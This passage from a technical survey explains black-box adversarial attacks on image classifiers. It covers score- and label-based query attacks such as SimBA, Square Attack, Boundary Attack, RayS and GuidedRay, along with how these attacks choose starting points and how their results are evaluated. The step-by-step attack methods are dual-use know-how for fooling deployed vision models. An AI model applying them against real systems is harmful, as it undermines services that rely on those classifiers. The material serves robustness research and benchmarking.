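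In this respect NES is closer to a transfer-based attack than to the other score-based attack in the table. ZO-signSGD, another score-based attack in BlackboxBench, is even closer. It is roughly I-FGSM, except that it moves along the signs of a gradient estimated from queries instead of the surrogate's gradient.

The starting step is also easy to separate from the rest. The Boundary Attack implementation documented in Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks* lets the user supply a starting image or run a different attack to find one.

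### Attacks that strain the loop

Some attacks make many queries per iteration. With BlackboxBench's setting of 15 random directions per iteration, NES queries two images along each direction, one on either side of the current image. That makes 30 queries per iteration, so a limit of 10,000 queries allows about 333 iterations. Both versions of the pseudocode, however, compare the iteration number t with N, the maximum number of queries. Taken literally, they would allow NES to run for 10,000 iterations and make 300,000 queries. Attacks therefore have to be compared by the number of queries they make rather than the number of iterations.

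In every iteration, HopSkipJump estimates a gradient from labels, searches for a suitable step size, and then uses binary search to return to the decision boundary. The binary search is itself a small copy of the loop, with midpoints as its proposals. *TtBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) also uses a binary search within a larger search. Its label-only attack mixes the current direction with a direction perpendicular to the boundary, and the binary search sets the weight of the mixture. The shared loop therefore has to allow smaller loops inside it, because a single entry under "propose" or "ask" would omit most of what these attacks do.

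Other attacks update a direction or a distribution at each step instead of an image. The attack by Cheng and colleagues searches over directions, and a direction gives an image only once the distance to the boundary is known. NES can be described as updating a distribution from which it samples images. *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (2020) describes it as minimising the expected value of the objective over this search distribution. The loop still applies if "current image" becomes "current state", but the acceptance check can then take many queries, while comparing two images takes only one query for each.

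Trained generators are a worse fit. An attacker can train a network that takes a clean image and outputs a perturbation in one pass, instead of searching for a perturbation for each image. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019) mentions earlier work that trained an attacker model on the target's scores. In the simplest case, the attack on a new image starts from the clean image, makes one proposal and stops. The loop runs during training, where it updates the generator's weights rather than an image.

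This changes when the attacker makes the queries, as well as moving the steps. As with the surrogate that Papernot and colleagues trained, the attacker makes the queries before the first attack, so a limit on queries per image is not very informative unless it also counts those earlier queries.

Some attacks that use a generator still follow the loop. CG-Attack, a score-based method in BlackboxBench, draws its perturbations from a generative model. The attacker trains this model using a surrogate, then adjusts some of its parameters based on the target's outputs. The generator supplies the proposals, and the loop applies to the attack on each image.

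A transfer-based attack may also refine its surrogate before the loop begins. BlackboxBench's pseudocode includes this as a step that replaces the surrogate f′ with a refined model f″. One such method, LGV, continues training the surrogate at a high learning rate, saves the weights along the way, and then attacks the saved models in turn. In the BlackboxBench configuration, the extra training takes ten passes through the training data. Refinement requires no queries to the target, but it can take much more compute than the attack itself.

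The simplest remedy is to add a preparation stage before the pipeline begins. Zheng and colleagues do this for methods that modify the surrogate, but preparation and attack can overlap. GhostNet makes altered copies of a surrogate during the attack. MCG, a score-based attack that also uses surrogates, fine-tunes its surrogate on the target's outputs during the attack, so the surrogate is part of the state carried from one step to the next.

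*Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, adds a fourth category, called non-traditional, for attacks that don't follow the standard assumptions about the attacker. BlackboxBench covers only perturbations limited by a norm. The attacker uses the norm only to make a candidate, check it or decide whether to stop, so an attack with another measure of size could keep the same steps.

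### One algorithm with interchangeable feedback

BlackboxBench gives many different algorithms a common description. An alternative is to write one algorithm that accepts different kinds of feedback. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization*, did this for scores and labels. For a targeted attack, they solve

minimise f(x + δ) + γ‖δ‖²

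over perturbations δ that stay within the ℓ∞ budget and leave a valid image. The number γ sets how much the attacker cares about the total size of the perturbation, and f measures how far the image is from the target class.

Only f depends on the type of feedback. If the model returns scores, f is the log-probability of the most probable other class minus that of the target class, or zero once the target class ranks first. If the model returns only a label, f is −1 when that label is the target class and 1 when it isn't.

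The two parts of the problem are difficult in different ways. The attacker can learn about f only through queries, but can compute the size of the perturbation and check its limits for free. Zhao and colleagues separate the parts with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a standard optimisation technique. It gives the size term its own copy of the perturbation, z, and pushes the two copies to agree. Each iteration makes three updates:

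1. **Shrink z.** Compute a = δ − u/ρ, multiply it by ρ/(ρ + 2γ), and cut off any entry that breaks the limits. This takes no queries.
2. **Improve δ.** Estimate the gradient ĝ of f from queries, then replace δ with (ηδ + ρz + u − ĝ)/(η + ρ).
3. **Update u.** Add ρ(z − δ) to u, which is a running record of the disagreement between the copies.

ρ controls how strongly the copies are pulled together, and η limits how far δ moves in one iteration. With ρ = 10 and γ = 1, the values used for handwritten digits, the first update multiplies a by 10/12. If a is (0.3, 0.06) and the budget is 0.2, this gives z = (0.25, 0.05), which the cut-off then reduces to (0.2, 0.05).

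To estimate the gradient, Zhao and colleagues measure f at the current image and at 20 random points around it, which takes 21 queries when the classifier returns scores. When it returns only a label, f has no slope to measure, so they replace each value of f with its average over ten slightly perturbed images. This takes about 210 queries per iteration. The label version also starts from an image of the target class, while the score version starts with no perturbation.

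Once the score version succeeds, f is zero and the remaining term penalizes larger perturbations, so the attack continues to shrink the perturbation while keeping the target label, much as a decision-based attack does from the start. In the reconstructed loop, both versions accept every step, and the memory includes z and u.

Because the two versions share an algorithm, they give a cleaner idea of what scores are worth than the results of Ilyas and colleagues, whose algorithm changed along with the feedback. On ImageNet, Zhao and colleagues report these query counts:

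| Goal | With scores | With labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 891 | 11,742 | 13 |
| Targeted | 16,058 | 1.52 million | 95 |

Even this comparison isn't entirely fair. The query counts for score-based attacks stop at the first success, while those for label-based attacks stop when the ℓ2 distance matches that of ZOO, the attack of Chen and colleagues, at its first success. Averaging ten labels for each value of f also multiplies the queries per iteration by ten. That could account for most of the gap in the untargeted case, but not in the targeted one.

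The framework also allows one step to be changed while the others stay fixed. For example, the gradient estimate can be replaced with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past answers and uses it to choose the next point. On handwritten digits, this reduced the average number of queries from 494 to 52, but the success rate fell from 98.3% to 87% and the average ℓ2 perturbation rose from about 2 to 7.7. Changing the measure of perturbation size affects only the z update. When Zhao and colleagues minimised the number of changed pixels instead of the ℓ2 norm, the average number of changed pixels fell from 483 to 18.5, but the ℓ2 norm rose from 1.93 to 9.72.

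ADMM has no acceptance check, so unlike BlackboxBench's pipeline, it does not cover the Boundary Attack or Square Attack. But its two versions share an objective and nearly all their steps, while BlackboxBench's query-based families share mainly the names of their steps.

Transfer could fit into the ADMM framework too. Zhao and colleagues note that an attacker with access to the gradient can use it directly in the δ update, and a surrogate's gradient could take its place. They did not test this and used transfer only as a separate baseline, which had targeted success rates of 30.6% on handwritten digits and 8.5% on CIFAR-10.

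## Initialisation: where the search starts

The score-based version of Zhao and colleagues' algorithm starts at the clean image, and the label-based version starts at an image of the target class. Most score-based and label-based attacks differ in the same way, because scores are informative at the clean image but labels are informative only near the decision boundary. An attacker who sees only labels therefore usually starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the clean one.

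Brendel and colleagues point out that starting with a large perturbation and shrinking it reverses the logic of nearly all earlier attacks. As a result, a decision-based attack that runs out of queries usually returns an image that is misclassified but too far from the original, whereas a score-based attack returns one that is close enough but still correctly classified.

### Noise and images of the target class

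For an untargeted attack, Brendel and colleagues draw every pixel value at random from the full range and redraw until the target model gives a wrong label. In the two-pixel example, the misclassified region covers a quarter of all valid images, so this takes four draws on average.

A targeted attack starts from any image that the model already assigns to the target class, because the model is unlikely to assign noise to one particular class out of many. The model's label for the starting image can be correct. For example, to make the model call a tiger cat a dalmatian, Brendel and colleagues start from a photograph of a dalmatian and move it towards the image of the cat.

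Noise can fail as a starting point even in an untargeted attack. *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of Face Forgery Detection with Decision-based Black-box Attacks* (2023) concerns detectors that label a face as real or fake. These detectors usually label a noisy face as fake, so noise doesn't give a valid start to an attacker who wants a fake to pass as real. Three established label-only attacks, including HopSkipJump and SignFlip, had success rates close to 0% because they never found a valid start. With only two classes, there is only one wrong label, so an untargeted attack is as hard as a targeted one. Real faces would be valid starts, but may leave visible artefacts.

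Some attacks search a generator's latent space, the compact codes from which it produces images, so they must start from a point in that space. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) encodes a corrected version of the target-class image, then uses binary search to reach the boundary. If the encoded image is not classified as the target class, the attack adjusts it with up to 50 gradient steps, so initialisation can require a differentiable model as well as labels.

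### Two starts at almost the same distance

Suppose the attacker in the two-pixel example can start from either (0.9, 0.8) or (0.6, 1.0). The target model misclassifies both points, and they are almost equally far from the clean image at (0.5, 0.5). Binary search along the line from the clean image to each point gives very different results.

| Start | ℓ2 distance of the start | Boundary point on the line | Its ℓ2 distance | Its ℓ∞ distance |
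|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.8) | 0.500 | (0.682, 0.636) | 0.227 | 0.182 |
| (0.6, 1.0) | 0.510 | (0.571, 0.857) | 0.364 | 0.357 |

The smallest possible ℓ2 distance is 0.224, so an attacker who starts from (0.9, 0.8) is nearly finished after one binary search. Starting from (0.6, 1.0) leaves a perturbation 63% larger than the minimum. The starting point's direction matters here, and its distance is a poor guide to how good it is.

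*CGBA* (2023) therefore recommends trying several images of the target class and keeping the direction with the nearest boundary point. Even a few images improved the attack significantly. Trying more candidates can take few extra queries if the attacker compares directions with single queries, as Sign-OPT does. At a distance of 0.227 towards (0.6, 1.0), the label is still correct, so the attacker can drop that direction immediately.

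In this example, a bad start only adds queries, because the boundary is straight and every path along it can lead to the same nearest point. A curved boundary may have several points that are each closer than their neighbours, and the search can get stuck at one that is not the nearest overall. Brendel and colleagues found the Boundary Attack very stable in this respect, with ten runs on one image ending at two different solutions at similar distances. *BOSH* (2019), however, reports that about 400 random starts of Sign-OPT on a handwritten-digit network ended at distances from 1.36 to 1.55, a 14% gap between best and worst. The two findings are compatible, since they concern different attacks and "similar" distances could differ by 14%. Neither shows what happens when the attacker has too few queries to converge, which is when a good start should help most.

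### Pasting patches from other images

A photograph of the target class is far from the original partly because its background differs too. Diehl, Brunner and Knoll (2019), in *Copy and Paste*, kept the original photograph and added only the parts that make the target class recognisable:

1. Take several images of the target class and use a surrogate to find the regions that matter most for the label, such as an animal's eyes and nose.
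2. Cut out these regions, scale and shift them at random, and blend them into the original, making 50 candidates.
3. Rank the candidates by their distance from the original.
4. Query the target model in that order and start from the first candidate that it assigns to the target class.

The first ten candidates usually included a valid start, and the procedure found one for every image in the experiment. Such a start is closer to the original and differs from it in fewer pixels, so the attack can concentrate on those pixels instead of searching the whole image.

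Diehl and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with Inception-v3 as the target model and a random target class for each photograph. They used a refined version of the Boundary Attack, which normally starts from the closest available image of the target class. An attack counted as successful once the ℓ2 distance fell below 25.89.

| Start | Success within 500 queries | Within 1,000 | Within 15,000 | Median queries |
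|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest target-class image | 4% | 9% | 80% | 5,485 |
| Pasted patch | 29% | 38% | 90% | 1,541 |
| Pasted patch, attack retuned | 32% | 49% | 96% | 1,028 |

The paper's main result, an 81% reduction in the median query count, compares the first and last rows. The new start alone reduces the median by 72%, and retuning the attack to suit it accounts for the rest. These counts include the queries used to find the start.

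Some of the pasted images were already within the distance limit, so the attack ended at initialisation. Diehl and colleagues doubt that such images should count as adversarial. If a photograph visibly contains both a car and a dog, a classifier that labels it "dog" has not made much of a mistake. Part of the improvement therefore comes from a success criterion that accepts visible patches. Their method also uses a surrogate to choose the patches, although they expect other ways of cutting out the object to work.

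### Stripes at the edge of the budget

Score-based attacks need not start at the clean image. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, it randomly adds or subtracts the full ε for each colour channel. It uses stripes because convolutional networks, which process images with small sliding filters, are particularly sensitive to them.

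With two pixels side by side, this amounts to picking a random corner of the permitted square. One corner in four is misclassified, compared with one sixty-fourth of the square's area, so using the whole budget at once already improves the odds. The stripe pattern gives a further advantage on real images. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared four starts on ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05, leaving the rest of the attack unchanged:

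| Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 91 | 26 |
| Randomly placed squares | 90 | 20 |
| Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Across ten repetitions with different random seeds, the average had a standard deviation of only 2, so the advantage of vertical stripes over a random start is unlikely to be due to chance. The stripes more than halve the median but reduce the average by only a fifth, which suggests that they mainly help with images that were already easy to attack. The pattern was stronger when Andriushchenko and colleagues changed scattered pixels instead of squares during the search. Stripes then reduced the median from 132 to 48, while the average rose slightly, from 393 to 401.

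On VGG-16-BN, a variant of VGG-16, the median was one query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images. Zheng and colleagues say that score-based attacks start in the non-adversarial region, which is a reasonable rule but not always true.

The start matters much less under an ℓ2 budget, where four starts averaged between 616 and 696 queries. One possible reason is that stripes spread the ℓ2 budget over all the pixels. The budget in these tests was 5, so each of the 150,528 input values can change by only about 0.013, roughly a quarter of the change allowed in the ℓ∞ attack.

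### Random starts on a surrogate

The transfer-based pipeline in BlackboxBench starts at the clean image. One of its attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD), is I-FGSM started from a random point within the budget.

With a linear surrogate, the starting point makes no difference if the attack runs long enough. If the surrogate has the correct signs in the two-pixel example, eight steps of 0.05 reach (0.7, 0.7) from anywhere in the permitted square. On a curved surface, different starts can lead to different results. The clean image may also be a bad place to measure a gradient, since some defences create a plateau around it.

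More random starts can make an attack much stronger. In a white-box test by Andriushchenko and colleagues, PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 2.5 reduced a defended digit classifier's accuracy to 69.2% with one random start per image, 51.3% with ten and 36.0% with a hundred. A transfer-based attacker can also use many restarts, because they take computing time but no queries. However, the attacker can only see which restart works best on the surrogate, and a different one might have worked better on the target.

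### Finding a direction towards a chosen class

Decision-based attacks generally need a misclassified starting point, but RayS does not. It considers only sign directions, in which every pixel value changes by the same amount, either up or down. It begins with the direction that raises every value, then flips blocks of signs until it finds a direction that changes the label. This works well for untargeted attacks, but in the targeted ImageNet experiments in *GuidedRay*, RayS found no direction leading to the target class in 1,000 trials of up to 10,000 queries each.

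GuidedRay uses the RayS search but takes its first direction from a reference image of the target class. The direction's sign at each pixel is positive where the reference has a higher value than the clean image and negative where it has a lower one. This discards the sizes of the differences, so the direction may miss the target class. In the two-pixel example, the model misclassifies (1.0, 0.4), but the resulting direction raises the first pixel and lowers the second by equal amounts. It touches the boundary only at the corner (1, 0) and never crosses it.

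*GuidedRay* measured how often such directions work by testing 200 distances along each one, using 5,000 clean images from each dataset. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Dataset | Reference from another class | Reference from the target class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 10.1% |

A reference from the target class helps a lot, but it still fails about nine times in ten on ImageNet. GuidedRay therefore makes many variants of the reference by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours. It tests each variant's direction with one query, at the variant's ℓ2 distance from the clean image. If the model returns the target class, binary search finds the boundary. Otherwise the attack tries the next variant, even though the rejected direction might have worked at another distance.

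Variety among the candidate directions matters more than the quality of each one. On CIFAR-10, at least one direction worked in 73% of trials with a set of 200 similar directions, compared with 98% of trials with a varied set. The share of individual directions that worked was almost the same, at 38% for the similar set and 40% for the varied one.

The next table shows how often each method found a working direction within 10,000 queries and how many queries it used on average, including failed searches.

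| Dataset | RayS | GuidedRay, 1 reference | GuidedRay, 10 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 41.6% (5,848) | 90.6% (1,292) | 98.5% (334) |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.5% (8,975) | 41.2% (6,276) | 61.3% (4,539) |
| ImageNet | 0% (10,000) | 42.0% (6,264) | 75.1% (3,289) |

With one reference and 5,000 queries in total, GuidedRay's targeted attack succeeded on 81.0% of CIFAR-10 images, 30.4% of CIFAR-100 images and 40.2% of ImageNet images. The best competing attacks reached 69.5%, 26.1% and 35.5%. With thirty references, GuidedRay's ImageNet success rate rose to 77.4%. The ImageNet perturbation limit was a generous ε = 0.2, which allows every pixel value to change by up to a fifth of its full range.

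In another experiment, the start mattered more than the search. Random flipping, which is cruder than the RayS search, succeeded on 69.5% of CIFAR-10 images from GuidedRay's start, while the RayS search succeeded on 38.9% from its original start.

Finding a start is hard partly because of the use of sign directions, though. HopSkipJump can start from the reference image, which the model already assigns to the target class, so it can't fail at this stage. GuidedRay's advantage also nearly disappears in untargeted attacks. At 5,000 queries, its success rate is 56.6% on CIFAR-10 and 93.9% on ImageNet, compared with 54.1% and 93.4% for RayS.

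*GuidedRay*'s one-query test accepted 47.2% of the directions taken from unaltered ImageNet references, but only 10.1% reached the target class in a scan of 200 distances per direction. The 47.2% is hard to reconcile with the other figures, because a single query should not find more than a thorough scan. The scan kept pixel values within the valid range, while the formula for the one-query test has no such limit, which may explain some of the gap.

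### When failed starts drop out of the results

An attack that fails to start on difficult images can look better if the results leave those images out. On CIFAR-10, RayS succeeds on 38.9% of all images and GuidedRay on 81.0%. Dividing these rates by the share of images on which each attack found a start reverses the ranking, giving about 94% for RayS and 89% for GuidedRay. The adjusted rates are approximate because the search for a start was limited to 10,000 queries and the full attacks to 5,000. RayS probably does well on this measure because the images on which it finds a start are easier.

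An average query count that covers only successful attacks likewise doesn't show how many attacks failed. On CIFAR-10, RayS averages 1,664 queries and GuidedRay 1,628, although GuidedRay succeeds on twice as many images.

Zheng and colleagues plot the queries needed for each image, but they treat failed starts differently for decision-based and score-based attacks. The decision-based plot omits images on which the attack found no start. The score-based plot includes all 1,000 images and records failed starts as zero queries. A failed start there presumably means that the model had already misclassified the clean image. ResNet-50, the target model, classifies about 76% of ImageNet images correctly, so roughly 240 images may appear as successes that needed no queries. Comparing the two plots directly would be misleading, because the missing images make decision-based attacks look more reliable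 than they are and the zeros make score-based attacks appear to need fewer queries than they do.

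## Random search: proposing changes without a gradient

From a starting image, random search draws a change from some distribution, queries the target model on the changed image, and uses the answer to decide whether to keep the change. Each draw builds on the best image so far rather than replacing the whole perturbation. Andriushchenko and colleagues trace the method to Rastrigin in 1963, whose version drew each change from a sphere of fixed radius.

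Suppose the attacker in the two-pixel example sees scores and the distribution contains four changes: raise or lower either pixel by 0.2.

| Query | Image | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5), clean | 0.5 | |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.5), raise x₁ | 0.1 | keep |
| 3 | (0.7, 0.3), lower x₂ | 0.3 | discard |
| 4 | (0.7, 0.7), raise x₂ | −0.1 | misclassified |

Two useful changes of 0.2 each are enough, but the attacker would need at least seven if each were 0.05. The loop is easy to write, so most of the design work is in choosing the distribution from which changes are drawn.

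### SimBA: one direction at a time

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, presented SimBA, a score-based attack that fits into 20 lines of code. It needs a step size α and a list of orthonormal directions, meaning that each has length one and any two are at right angles. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Pick a direction q at random from those not yet used.
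2. Add αq to the image and query the target model. If the probability of the true class falls, keep the change.
3. Otherwise, subtract αq instead and query again. If neither version helps, discard q.

One of the two signs will usually help, so the attacker doesn't need to choose the direction carefully. An update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average.

The perturbation stays small because the steps are at right angles to each other. By Pythagoras' theorem, T kept steps of length α give a perturbation of ℓ2 length √T · α, whichever directions were used. With α = 0.2, the value in the experiments, 400 kept steps give a length of 4.

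Guo and colleagues tried two lists of directions. In the first, each direction changes one colour value of one pixel. The second uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which writes an image as a sum of waves, and includes only waves from the lowest eighth of the frequencies. These waves change large areas smoothly.

With two pixels, the low-frequency direction raises both equally. A step of length 0.2 along it lowers the margin by 0.42, compared with 0.4 for the first pixel alone and 0.2 for the second. The high-frequency direction, which raises one pixel and lowers the other, lowers the margin by only 0.14. The low-frequency step lowers it more because both pixels affect the margin in the same direction. Something similar seems to happen in photographs. On ResNet-50, Guo and colleagues found that 98% of low-frequency directions lowered the true class's probability with one sign or the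 other, compared with 73% of single-pixel directions.

Their results on ResNet-50 were:

| Goal and list | Average queries | Median queries | Average ℓ2 size | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, pixels | 1,665 | 944 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| Untargeted, low frequencies | 1,283 | 582 | 3.06 | 97.8% |
| Targeted, pixels | 7,899 | 7,038 | 9.53 | 100% |
| Targeted, low frequencies | 8,824 | 4,854 | 7.04 | 96.5% |

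Low frequencies help on typical images but cause the attack to fail on some others. In the targeted attack, the low-frequency version had still not solved about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version solved them all. On the small images of CIFAR-10, the low-frequency list had no advantage, averaging 353 queries compared with 322 for the pixel list.

SimBA also worked on Google Cloud Vision, where it removed the top three labels from about 70% of 50 images within 5,000 queries, which cost $7.50 per image at the time.

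*Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) tested a list made up of the main directions in which gradients vary. This list easily beat single pixels but only matched a well-tuned DCT list, which suggests that no single fixed list would do much better than the DCT.

Keeping the search directions at right angles to one another also has a drawback. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that SimBA adds only a small change at each step and can never undo a poor one, because no later direction overlaps with an earlier one.

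### Square Attack: patches at the full budget

Square Attack makes much larger changes. Under an ℓ∞ budget, its start already moves every colour value by +ε or −ε, apart from values cut off at the edge of the valid range. Each proposal then does the following:

1. Choose the side of a square from a fixed schedule, and place the square at random.
2. For each of the three colour channels, choose +2ε or −2ε at random and add it to every value in the square.
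3. Clip any value that is now more than ε from the clean image.

A value at −ε that rises by 2ε becomes +ε. A value already at +ε would become +3ε, but clipping returns it to +ε. The proposal therefore sets the perturbation throughout the square to the maximum magnitude, ε, and a later square can reverse an earlier one.

The squares shrink on a schedule, much as gradient methods reduce their step size. The first covers 5% of the image, and the area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 of the 10,000 iterations. On a 224 × 224 image, the side shrinks from 50 pixels to 35, then 25, and eventually 3.

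The patches are square so that they contain as many positions of a convolutional filter as possible, since a patch has most influence on a filter that lies entirely inside it. With 36 pixels and a 3 × 3 filter, a 6 × 6 patch contains 16 positions, a 4 × 9 patch 14, a 3 × 12 patch 10 and a 2 × 18 patch none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of pixels, a square or the shape closest to one always contains the most. The argument concerns only the first layer of the network, but their experiments on ResNet-50 agree with it. All the versions below start from vertical stripes.

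| Shape of the change | Signs | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | independent for every value | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | one per colour channel | 339 | 53 |
| Square | independent for every value | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | one per colour channel | 93 | 16 |
| Square | one per colour channel | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the pixels into a square matters most, and giving each channel a single sign roughly halves the remaining queries.

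Only the version in the third row has a convergence guarantee. If the objective is smooth and there is no budget, the smallest expected gradient norm over T iterations shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The search therefore approaches a point where the objective is flat, which need not be an adversarial example. The final attack doesn't meet these conditions, but it needs less than half as many queries as the third-row version.

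With ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, Square Attack averaged 197 queries on Inception-v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16-BN, and failed on at most 0.3% of images. An earlier attack, Parsimonious, also uses only +ε and −ε but changes blocks on a fixed grid, which it refines as the search goes on. It averaged 722 queries on Inception-v3 and failed on 1.5% of images. Square Attack can place a patch anywhere, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

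### Why corners save queries, and why ℓ2 is harder

An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each pixel value separately, so if the margin is linear in the input, the best image for the attacker is at a corner of the permitted region. The signs of the gradient alone determine which corner, as in the fast gradient sign method. Real networks aren't linear, but successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually lie at or near corners too.

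The attacker still has 150,528 signs to choose for an ImageNet photograph. Changing whole blocks of pixels together reduces this to 147 for a 7 × 7 grid with one sign per colour in each block. This loses detail, but the attacker doesn't need to get every sign right. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* cites earlier findings that getting the signs right for the top 20–30% of gradient entries is enough for success rates above 70%.

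Neighbouring pixels have similar gradients on average, which is the usual explanation for why blocks work, but this doesn't hold for the largest gradient entries, which matter most. The same paper found that the signs of the largest 2% of entries alternate almost pixel by pixel in convolutional networks and about every two pixels in vision transformers. A block therefore can't match the strongest part of the gradient. Blocks may still work because random search makes large changes and measures their whole effect, whereas the gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes.

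Under an ℓ2 budget, knowing the sign of each pixel's effect is no longer enough, because the best direction changes each pixel in proportion to its effect. Moving unimportant pixels too far uses up budget that would lower the margin more elsewhere. Suppose the two-pixel attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.23. Raising both pixels equally uses it up at (0.663, 0.663), where the margin is still 0.01. Moving in the direction (2, 1) with the same budget reaches (0.706, 0.603), where the margin is −0.01.

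For a linear model with gradient g and n pixels, a direction made only of signs has to go further than the best direction by a factor of

√n · ‖g‖₂ / ‖g‖₁,

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The factor is 1.05 in the example. If only 1% of the pixels matter, and all of those matter equally, it is 10.

Changes also stop being independent once the budget is full, because a larger change in one place requires a smaller one elsewhere. The ℓ2 version of Square Attack handles this by choosing two windows, erasing the perturbation in one and using the freed budget in the other. The new pattern has two peaks of opposite sign and weakens with distance from them, because ℓ2 perturbations tend to be concentrated in a few places.

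Square Attack also outperforms other attacks under an ℓ2 budget, but by less than under ℓ∞. On ResNet-50 with the ℓ∞ budget, Bandits, a score-based attack that estimates gradients, averaged 727 queries, ten times as many as Square Attack. With an ℓ2 budget of 5, Bandits averaged 939 queries and Square Attack 616, which is a ratio of 1.5. These averages include only successful attacks, and under ℓ2 Bandits failed on 6.8% of images while Square Attack failed on 0.7%, so the true gap is wider than this ratio. The low-frequency version of SimBA averaged 582 queries in the same ℓ2 test but failed on 12.7% of images. On the images where all three attacks succeeded, Square Attack averaged 287 queries and SimBA 563.

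Low frequencies and local patterns thus remain useful under ℓ2. What fades is the advantage of corners.

### STROKE: visible rectangles

A random search can also limit the area it changes instead of the size of the change. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, cover parts of the image with thin, solid rectangles that look like scratches. A proposal consists of a random position, angle and colour for a rectangle of fixed size, usually 24 × 2 pixels in untargeted attacks. The attack uses scores and has two phases:

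1. **Add.** Draw 25 random rectangles, query each one on top of the current image, and keep the best. Repeat until the rectangles cover the intended area.
2. **Refine.** Remove one rectangle, put back the others, and try 25 replacements. Move on to the next rectangle and repeat.

About 21 rectangles of 48 pixels each cover 2% of a 224 × 224 image, so the first phase takes roughly 525 queries if the attack doesn't succeed sooner. The second phase helps most when the attack can cover only a small part of the image. With 18 × 2 rectangles on ResNet-50, it raised the success rate from 64.0% to 84.6% at 1% coverage, but only from 95.6% to 99.4% at 2%.

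Gupta and colleagues offer no guarantee. Their main untargeted result on ResNet-50, at a nominal 2% coverage and with up to 10,000 queries, is a 98.4% success rate with an average of 796 queries. This average counts each failure as 10,000 queries, which adds about 160 to it. They reran two patch attacks on the same hardware:

| Attack | Success | Average queries | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
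| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

STROKE uses only slightly fewer queries than IMPACT, which evolves irregular patches, but takes about a hundredth of the time. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, STROKE succeeded on 43.0% of images, compared with a published 57.8% for IMPACT.

STROKE stops adding rectangles when the average coverage across the batch reaches 2%. Images that it solves early keep only a few rectangles and lower this average, so the difficult ones can end up with more than 2% coverage. Some of the attack's success may therefore come from covering more of the hardest images.

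The exact shape seems to matter little. Circles and ellipses of similar area succeeded on 95.2% to 96.8% of images on ResNet-50, and did slightly better than most rectangles on a vision transformer. A few numbers describe each of these shapes, so the search space is much smaller than if the attack chose every pixel freely.

### Boundary Attack: along a sphere, then inwards

An attacker who sees only labels can't rank two images with the same label by their scores, but can rank them by distance from the clean image. The Boundary Attack therefore builds progress into the proposal. Brendel and colleagues start from a misclassified image and make each proposal in two moves:

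1. Draw Gaussian noise, scale it to a set fraction of the current distance, and project the result onto the sphere around the clean image that passes through the current one. The distance stays the same.
2. Take a small step straight towards the clean image.

If the label is still wrong, the new image is closer and just as good in every other way.

Suppose the two-pixel attacker has reached the boundary near (0.682, 0.636), at a distance of 0.227. With two pixels, the sphere is a circle, so the first move can go only two ways. If the move's length is a fifth of the distance, one way leads to (0.705, 0.598), which the model misclassifies, and the other to (0.652, 0.669), which it labels correctly. From the first point, a 1% step inwards reaches (0.703, 0.597) at a distance of 0.225, almost the minimum of 0.224. A 2% step would have restored the correct label.

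The example also shows how the attack sets its step sizes. Close up, the boundary is nearly straight, so about half of all sideways moves should leave the label wrong. If far fewer do, the boundary curves noticeably within one step, and the attack shortens the sideways move. It adjusts the inward step the same way, based on the share of inward steps that succeed.

With 150,528 values instead of two, nearly every random sideways move is almost useless. A random direction typically has only about 1/388 of its length along any one chosen direction, since 388 is the square root of 150,528. This is probably the main reason the attack is slow. On ResNet-50, Brendel and colleagues counted 1.2 million queries per image before the attack converged, while a white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner needed 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. Reaching a perturbation too small to notice took far fewer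 queries. In one targeted example, the image was clearly a cat to human eyes after about 10,000 queries, although the model still classified it as a dalmatian.

The Evolutionary Attack replaces this undirected noise with draws shaped by its covariance matrix.

### RayS: directions made of signs

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) applies the idea of corners to label-only attacks. It minimises g(θ), the distance to the boundary, over sign directions only, and each proposal flips one block of signs. The attack goes through the blocks in order rather than at random, but Zheng and colleagues still class it as random search and found it the best label-only attack in that category.

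At stage s, RayS divides the direction into 2ˢ blocks of consecutive values and tries flipping the signs in each block, then moves on to blocks half the size. An attack that takes 574 queries, the average on ResNet-50, can't get beyond the stage with 512 blocks, where each block still contains about 294 values. RayS therefore usually succeeds without choosing the sign of any pixel individually.

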